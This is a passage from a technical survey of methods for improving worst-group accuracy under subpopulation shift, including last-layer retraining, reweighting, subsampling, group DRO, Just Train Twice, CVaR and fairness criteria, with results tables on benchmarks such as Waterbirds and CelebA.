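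|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on backgrounds unusual for their class recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey. A network's score for an image is also roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background, so a strong enough background score can outweigh the score for a bird that the network recognises.

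### Retraining the last layer

This result led to last-layer retraining, in a version that Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training data, without group labels.
2. Assemble a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues took theirs from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
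3. Discard the final layer, freeze the rest of the network, and compute the features of the balanced examples.
4. Fit a new final layer to these features by logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the new layer ignore some features completely.

The method averages the weights from fits on ten random balanced subsets. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. The table compares the results with those of ERM and group DRO.

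| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining roughly matches group DRO on three of the four datasets, although group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. Retraining does have the advantage of fitting weights to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. Average accuracy falls because it weights groups by their training proportions, under which the spurious feature is helpful.

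Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. They varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the two stages of training. Their result conflicts with some earlier studies, which reported gains even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Those gains would mean that retraining helps by itself.

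Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point, but when they measured it on four datasets, they found no strong evidence of it within the usual length of training. They also explain that some methods succeed without group labels because they give more weight to held-out examples that the network gets wrong. Many of these examples come from small groups, so the weighting effectively makes the data more balanced.

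### Whether robust training learns better features

Group DRO trains every layer, so it could in principle learn better features than ERM. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the last layer of ERM and group DRO networks on the same balanced data. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%.

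Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the validation data came from later years than the training data. Group DRO thus seems to succeed mainly by finding better weights for the final layer.

The same appears true of regularisation. On CelebA, the ERM network without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Early stopping also made little difference to the features, even where it greatly improved the original network's worst-group accuracy.

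Architecture and pretraining matter far more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. A large ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then on ImageNet itself reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A ResNet50 with random initial weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images.

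Waterbirds is a poor test of what ERM learns from biased data, because pretrained features already work well on it. A pretrained ResNet50 that had seen no Waterbirds training images scored 88.2% once it had a new final layer, and training the features with ERM raised this only to 92.9%. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone scored 94.0% before ERM training and 94.3% after. Its pretraining data include many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so it could already recognise them. On the other datasets, training improved the features of every model.

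Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained ResNet18 networks from random weights, which removes the help from pretraining. They measured accuracy on images where the spurious feature is misleading:

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals (four classes of animal) | 39.8 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| UrbanCars (several spurious features) | 73.0 | 87.1 | 82.2 |

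On Waterbirds, retraining gained only 5.9 points, and group DRO did not do much better. The training set is probably too small for a network to learn birds well from scratch. The large gains on the other two datasets show that ERM can learn useful core features from biased data without pretraining.

### Which shifts the last layer can correct

Most of these datasets contain a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues used SubpopBench, their benchmark of twelve datasets, to examine other kinds of shift. They trained the feature extractor and the classifier separately, each on either ordinary or balanced data, and grouped the datasets by their main kind of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

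| Main kind of shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A simple calculation suggests why the classifier matters so much in the first two rows. Suppose that the core features $x_c$ and the attribute $a$ are independent once the label is known. The log-odds of label 1 are then a sum of three terms:

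$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x_c\mid 1)}{P(x_c\mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(a\mid 1)}{P(a\mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}$$

In the Waterbirds training data, the last term lowers the log-odds of "waterbird" by 1.2, because waterbirds are rarer. The middle term adds 2.9 on a water background and subtracts 2.9 on land. A new final layer can cancel the class term by changing the constant $b$. It can also cancel the background term by changing the weights $w$, if the features represent the background separately from the bird.

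With attribute imbalance alone, the rare attribute is equally rare in every class, so the middle term is zero and there is nothing to cancel. The network was trained on few examples with that attribute, and its core features may work badly on them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM features are good enough only for certain shifts, but their evidence on attribute imbalance is weak. A gain of 1.1 points is small when ERM's score on MultiNLI, one of the datasets with this shift, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. By default, Yang and colleagues also assume that the attributes are unknown, so they balance the classes instead of the groups. This would change nothing in MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups in MultiNLI, retraining the last layer gained 8.8 points.

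More recent work tests the conclusion with other classifiers on frozen ERM features. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final layer with 15 prototypes per class. A prototype is a learned point in feature space, and the closer an example is to a class's prototypes, the higher that class's predicted probability. Each prototype is trained on a different random sample with balanced classes, with a penalty for similarity between prototypes of the same class. This lets different prototypes represent different groups without group labels.

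They tried the method on SubpopBench's ERM networks and on their own networks, which they had trained for longer and, for images, with stronger data augmentation. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | With prototypes | Longer ERM | Longer ERM with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
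| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| ImageNetBG (unfamiliar backgrounds) | 76.8 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| Living17 (unfamiliar subtypes of animal) | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |

The last three rows show that a new classifier can help with attribute imbalance or absent attributes. On these three datasets, the prototypes clearly beat an equally large ensemble of linear classifiers, so part of the problem was that the final layer was linear. On ImageNetBG, though, longer training and stronger augmentation closed most of the gap by themselves, and the prototypes then added only 1.7 points.

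With group labels on the validation data, the prototypes reached 74.8% on MultiNLI. But To and colleagues also list 63.8% for ordinary last-layer retraining with those labels, which is below ERM and far below the 74.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported. The benefit of retraining on this dataset therefore depends heavily on details of the procedure.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, make a much smaller change to the classifier. They keep the old final layer and set aside 20% of the training data. They weight each held-out example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the network's predicted probability for the correct label, so errors count more. They then find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and learn a correction to the scores using only those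 directions.

Without group labels, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA. Refitting the whole final layer instead reached only 82.0% on Waterbirds. The method also gained 6.1 points on intensive-care records, where the small groups are combinations of race and gender, and 3.3 points on MultiNLI.

In these results, most failures under spurious correlation and class imbalance arise in the last layer if the network has good features. This premise remains common in methods such as *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) and *HSFM* (2026). Under attribute imbalance, a better classifier helps more than SubpopBench suggested, but usually less than it does under spurious correlation. When attributes are absent, performance depends heavily on the features, although a non-linear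 classifier can make better use of them.

### Failures deeper in the network

No new classifier can recover information that the features do not contain, a limit that Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. A model can fail to learn a core feature when its training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by reusing the images that join a handwritten digit to a second picture, with the digit now as the spurious feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the model's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new final layer still worked well if the second picture was another digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or truck. When 1% of the training images were exceptions, the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy with all three kinds of picture.

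Retraining only the final layer also has a limited effect on a network's preference for texture over shape. On images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the final layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so most of the preference was in the earlier layers.

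In other cases, the network detects the core feature but loses or blurs it before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by giving the new classifier features from all layers. Chew and Wang trace part of the problem to average pooling. For each feature, the last convolutional layer produces one value per image region, and pooling averages these values. If a feature responds to a digit in one region and a truck in another, the average mixes the two responses.

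To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang swapped either the core or the spurious half of an image with that of another image and recorded how much the output changed. The core half accounted for 69.9% of the total change under ERM and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. They then replaced the plain average with one whose weights depend on the image, and trained these weights together with the final layer on balanced data. This raised the core half's share to 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

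On six datasets, this change improved accuracy on the misleading images by 1.2 to 4.0 points over last-layer retraining alone. It did not clearly help on coloured digits, where the core feature (shape) and the spurious feature (colour) occupy the same pixels.

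## How the alternatives change training

The alternatives to ERM change how much each training example counts, which examples stay in the training set, what the objective penalises, or how scores become decisions. They also differ in what a developer must know about group membership.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group membership in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, subsampling, group DRO | Yes | No |
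| Just Train Twice, conditional value at risk | No, but usually for tuning | No |
| Fairness penalties, adversarial removal | Yes | No |
| Separate classifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Group-specific thresholds | Only to set the thresholds | Yes |

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting gives every group the same total weight in the loss. With $K$ groups and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, it minimises

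$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, reweighting makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. In the earlier example, where everyone gets the same prediction and 90% of the true values are 0 and 10% are 1, reweighting moves the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5.

A developer can multiply each loss by its weight or sample small groups more often. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues sampled each group with equal probability. On Waterbirds, training then uses each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch, and each image of a landbird on land about once every three epochs.

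Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rare group and too little on the others.

Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group, then runs ordinary ERM. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. For any fixed model, the average loss on the subsample has the same expected value as the reweighted loss. In large networks, subsampling often works better than reweighting, even though reweighting uses all the data.

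### Why the weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship. On a typical test image, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed, while 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point did. (The first figure has less random variation, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks.)

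Byrd and Lipton also removed part of one class and adjusted the weights to compensate, but the trained network still favoured the larger class. The weights, unlike the composition of the data, had no lasting effect.

A linear model shows why. Suppose it has more inputs than training examples, and the examples' input vectors are linearly independent. With squared loss and weights $q_i$, one step of gradient descent is

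$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Every step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, whatever the weights are. From a given starting point, such steps can reach only one setting of the parameters that fits every example. The weights therefore change the path that training takes but not where it ends.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this also holds when the weights change during training, as they do in group DRO, provided that each weight settles at a positive value. In the paper's demonstration, which used five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, ERM, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had already explained formally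 why fixed weights lose their influence in classification with logistic loss.

A weight penalty can restore the effect, but only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the test with six images, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where the three methods ended up, but a penalty of 10 separated them.

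These theorems cover linear models and very wide, fully connected networks that train for a very long time. Ordinary training may stop well before the weights lose their influence. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments with BERT, the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Batch normalisation, which rescales features during training and is standard in image networks, also preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not.

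Another option is to change the loss function. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that require a larger margin for smaller groups, and a loss that falls more slowly than the logistic loss once an example is on the correct side of the boundary. With the second kind of loss, the weights do affect the final linear classifier.

### Why discarding data can work better

Subsampling changes which examples the model has to fit. In the earlier calculation with 3,000 examples and 300 exceptions, the model relied on the spurious feature because fitting the examples with it required weights with a squared norm of 1,201, compared with about 1,390 for the core feature.

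Discarding 2,400 majority examples leaves 300 majority and 300 minority examples. The solution based on the spurious feature still has to memorise the 300 minority examples, so its squared norm remains 1,201. The solution based on the core feature now has to fit only 600 noisy examples, so its squared norm falls to about 278. The preference for small weights therefore now favours the core feature. Reweighting keeps all 3,000 constraints and changes neither of the original squared norms.

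*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation, based on extreme values. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. If one class has 100 examples and the other 10,000, the boundary shifts by about 0.7 standard deviations towards the small class. Equal sample sizes remove this shift on average.

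When the imbalance is between groups within each class, extreme examples from the large groups can tilt the decision boundary so that it relies on the spurious feature. If the data have no tails, as in a uniform distribution, extra examples hardly move the extremes, so subsampling does not help.

To test the idea on real features, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the features of a fine-tuned ResNet50 to their four main directions of variation. They fitted one linear classifier to all the data and another to a balanced subsample. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups' features had tails, which is consistent with the theory but does not show that the tails caused the improvement.

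Subsampling lowered average accuracy on CelebA in this test from 95% to 90%. It also depends on the smallest group being large enough to learn from. The 224 images it leaves in Waterbirds may be enough to adapt a pretrained network, but probably not to train one from scratch.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss which, as shown earlier, equals the largest possible weighted average of the group losses:

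$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\, \hat R_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta\,\max_{q}\, \sum_g q_g\,\hat R_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training alternates between two updates:

1. **Group weights.** Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta_q \hat R_g(\theta)}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum. Groups with a high loss gain weight.
2. **Model.** Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\sum_g q_g\nabla\hat R_g(\theta)$.

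Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.1 and 0.1. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by 1% per step. If the losses did not change, the first group would have 73% of the weight after 100 steps. In practice its loss falls as its weight rises, which slows the shift.

Sagawa and colleagues designed these gradual updates because an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group currently had the highest loss, was sometimes unstable. They estimate the losses from random batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent. They prove that the error shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps when the loss is convex.

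For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights would lead to the same model as group DRO, although nobody knows those weights in advance. Such weights may not exist for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

### The effect of regularisation

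In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether group DRO works better when regularisation stops the network from fitting all its training data. They compared group DRO and ERM under default settings, with a much stronger weight penalty, and with early stopping. For ResNet50, they raised the penalty from the default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

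| Setting | Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Default | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
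| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

With strong regularisation, both methods make some training errors, but group DRO spreads them more evenly across the groups than ERM does.

Under default settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds, barely higher on MultiNLI and no higher on CelebA, although the paper states in its text that group DRO brought no improvement. Both networks classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, so the objective must have affected which of the many perfect fits the network reached. Batch normalisation might have preserved some of the effect of group DRO's weighting, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the CelebA network also used it and showed no gain.

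The widest gaps in the table also exaggerate the advantage of group DRO, because regularisation made ERM much worse on Waterbirds. For a fairer comparison at each method's best settings, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping points and selected by accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the improvement on these two datasets therefore comes from balancing the groups, and a smaller part from adapting the weights to the losses.

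Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, their rule-of-thumb estimate of the gap between a group's training and test loss, to each group's training loss before group DRO picks the worst group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, it overcompensated, and the model did worse on the large groups.

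Group DRO can also go wrong when one group's labels are noisier than the others'. That group's loss stays high whatever the model predicts, so the group keeps gaining weight even if more training on it doesn't improve the model.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) identifies two further problems with group DRO. First, it treats each group as a fixed distribution, so it offers no protection if the examples within a group change. An extension called hierarchical DRO also trains against small worst-case changes to each example's features, but a developer has to choose how large those changes should be. Second, many versions of group DRO have a parameter that limits how far the group weights can move from equality, and testing each value means training another model. Shen and colleagues instead learn such parameters during training by minimising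 the worst group's loss on validation data.

### Training without group labels

Labelling every training example with its group can be expensive. For a comment filter, someone would have to record every identity that each comment mentions. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced, uses the errors of an ERM model as a substitute for these labels:

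1. Train a network with ERM for a small number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network with ERM on the full training set, in which each misclassified example appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

If the errors on Waterbirds were exactly the 240 images whose background does not match the bird, $\lambda = 19$ would give them about as much total weight as the other 4,555. The method would still not balance the two small groups within those 240 images, because it does not distinguish between them.

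Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the worst-group accuracy gap between ERM and group DRO. Liu and colleagues found that the method still needs a small validation set with group labels, which they used to choose the length of the initial training, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group error.

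The initial network needs to make its errors on examples from the small groups. If it trains for too long, it fits every training example and leaves no errors to upweight, a weakness that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. If it stops too early, its errors may have little to do with the small groups. The errors are also likely to include mislabelled examples, which the final network then sees many times.

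Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses a single training run. It is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1$$

No group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can have a higher average loss than the CVaR at level $\alpha$. Minimising CVaR therefore limits the average loss of every such group, even if nobody knows which examples belong to it. To cover waterbirds on land, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.012.

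Hashimoto and colleagues tested a similar method on text autocompletion. It minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions within a certain chi-squared distance of the training data, and it protects a group with share $\alpha$ if the distance is at least $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. This minimum distance is 81 for a group with 10% of the data and 9,801 for one with 1%. Protecting a smaller group therefore requires training against more implausible distributions. The resulting limit on a group's loss is most useful when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

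For classifiers judged by accuracy, minimising CVaR achieves less than its definition suggests. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that with the 0-1 loss and a deterministic classifier,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min\{1,\ \text{error rate}/\alpha\}$$

A classifier with an error rate of 5% is wrong on half of the worst tenth of the data. The classifier with the lowest error rate, which ERM is meant to find, therefore also has the lowest CVaR. Because CVaR is computed over the worst examples rather than the worst group, two classifiers with the same error rate have the same CVaR even if one makes all its errors in a single small group. Real training uses cross-entropy instead of error rate, so minimising CVaR can still produce a different model from ERM.

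The equivalence does not hold for randomised predictions. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every example. Choosing one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90%, but each example has at most a 20% chance of being misclassified. The worst tenth of the data has an expected error rate of 20%, compared with 100% for any one of the five classifiers alone.

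Outliers are a more practical problem, because many of the examples with the highest losses are unusual or mislabelled. *DORO* (2021) examines this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Training with CVaR or the chi-squared method was unstable, but removing outliers made it stable and produced good results. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made the results worse again. *Contextures* (2025) reports that both methods did worse than ERM on COMPAS, on average and on the worst group.

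Just Train Twice also upweights examples with high losses, but it chooses them once, while CVaR training chooses them again in every batch. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice had much higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR training on the datasets they tested.

### Three definitions of fairness

Much work on fairness aims for equality between groups rather than high performance on the worst-off group. Let $A$ be an attribute such as sex, and let $Y$ be the true label and $\hat Y$ the prediction, each 0 or 1.

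- **Demographic parity** requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group: $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$ does not depend on $a$.
- **Equalised odds** requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group: $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, A=a)$ does not depend on $a$, for either value of $y$.
- **Max-min fairness** requires the worst-off group to do as well as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues trace it to the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, and treat accurate prediction as the good to be distributed.

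If accuracy measures how well off a group is, max-min fairness means maximising worst-group accuracy. Group DRO applies the same principle to loss, minimising the highest loss of any group. The other two criteria concern only differences between groups. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B have the outcome. Three models for this population show how much the criteria can disagree. Worst-group accuracy in this example is the lowest accuracy among four groups, one for each combination of attribute and label.

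| Model | True positive rate, A / B | True negative rate, A / B | Gap in positive predictions | Largest gap in odds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no" | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal error rates | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 18 points | 0 | 80% |
| Unequal error rates | 95% / 85% | 95% / 90% | 25 points | 10 points | 85% |

The useless model satisfies both equality criteria. The model with unequal error rates violates both but is more accurate in all four groups. With groups defined this way, equalised odds requires equal accuracy across groups that share a label, while worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

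### Penalties and the removal of attributes

A simple way to enforce a fairness criterion is to add a penalty to the ERM objective:

$$\hat R(f) + \lambda\,\Delta(f)$$

For demographic parity, $\Delta$ might be the difference between the groups' average scores. For equalised odds, it might be the same difference computed separately for each label. The penalty uses scores rather than yes-or-no predictions because the latter have no useful gradient. It needs group labels during training, but the finished model can make predictions without them. The penalty's main weakness is that it can close a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which critics call levelling down.

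Adversarial removal instead tries to learn features that contain no information about the attribute. It works like DANN, with the attribute in place of the domain. If the features have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, which gives demographic parity.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, show how this can create new bias when the outcome is more common in one group. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ with the outcome, and $e_a$ the group's error rate. The rate of positive predictions in a group can differ from $\pi_a$ by at most $e_a$. If that rate is the same in both groups, then

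$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If the outcome rates are 50% and 20%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30%, and one group may have all of that error. Aligning the features separately for each label avoids this conflict and gives equalised odds instead.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of alignment on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, using a method called fair normalising flows. To increase the difference in outcome rates, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate in the tabular datasets, and from women in the X-ray tasks. The table shows three of the seven tasks. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

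| Task | Training | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | ERM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Attribute removed | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| | Aligned for each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (tabular) | ERM | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| | Attribute removed | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| | Aligned for each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema (X-rays) | ERM | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
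| | Attribute removed | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | Aligned for each label | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Removing the attribute narrowed the demographic parity gap in all seven tasks. It widened the equalised odds gap in four of them and narrowed it in the other three, COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The removal was incomplete. On edema, classifiers trained to recover the attribute from the features still had an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98 under ERM.

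Aligning features across groups for each label reduced the equalised odds gap in six tasks, with little loss of AUROC. The exception was a dataset on crime in communities, where one of the relevant subsets had fewer than 80 rows. Alignment was also more robust to changes in outcome rates after training. But it generally makes calibration by group impossible, and it can hide real differences between groups. If one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease, the aligned features no longer have the same meaning in both groups.

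### Separate classifiers and thresholds

A developer who knows each person's group when the model is in use can train one classifier per group, which removes the trade-off between groups. In the product-review example, where group B is harder to please, this lowers the overall error rate from 27.5% to 12.5%. But each classifier learns only from its own group's examples, so a small group may lose more from having less data than it gains from having its own model. A common compromise is to share most of the network and train only the final layer separately for each group.

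Group-specific thresholds leave the trained model unchanged. The developer picks a cut-off $t_a$ for each group and predicts the outcome when the score is at least $t_a$. Cut-offs that give every group the same rate of positive predictions achieve demographic parity. Equalised odds is harder because each group's threshold has to match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups, which may require making some decisions at random.

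In the earlier example of a calibrated score, making the two groups' miss rates equal would increase errors. Scores were either 0.2 or 0.8, and a cut-off at 0.8 missed 20% of the people with the outcome in group A and 50% in group B. To lower group B's figure to 20%, the developer would also have to flag a random 60% of its members with a score of 0.2. False alarms among group B's members without the outcome would rise from 6% to 62%, and the group's error rate from 20% to 49%. The developer could instead raise group A's miss rate to 50%, but this would increase group A's error rate from 20% to 31% without benefiting group B. With a more informative score, either option would add fewer errors, but changing the thresholds cannot make the score more informative.

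### Language models

Language models rarely fit their pretraining text perfectly, so group weights can continue to affect the model throughout training. The groups are usually sources of text, such as web pages, books and code, and the weights determine how much the model trains on each source.

Applying group DRO directly would favour whichever source is hardest to predict, even if more training on it would not help. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) instead uses excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. The method first trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model with group DRO on each source's excess loss. The average group weights from that second run become the data mixture for a much larger model. With a small model of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion, the new mixture raised average accuracy on downstream tasks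 by 6.5 points over the dataset's default mixture.

In preference learning, a language model learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. The groups here are groups of annotators, and minimising the average loss favours the preferences of the largest group. Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give more weight to groups with a higher loss, and report better results for the worst-off groups on survey data about global opinions. However, reweighting cannot satisfy two groups that prefer opposite answers to the same prompt if the model cannot tell who is asking.

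## How tuning and model selection change the baseline's score

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from 6.7% to 85.5%. The studies behind these figures all minimise the same average loss on the same images, using a pretrained ResNet50. They differ in training length, regularisation strength, the number of settings tried and the method of choosing the final model. An alternative to ERM can therefore look like a large improvement or almost none, depending on which ERM result serves as the baseline.

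### ERM's scores on Waterbirds

| Worst-group accuracy | Study | Training | Model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | Sagawa and colleagues | 1 epoch | Fixed settings |
| 21.3 | Sagawa and colleagues | Weight penalty of 1.0 | Fixed settings |
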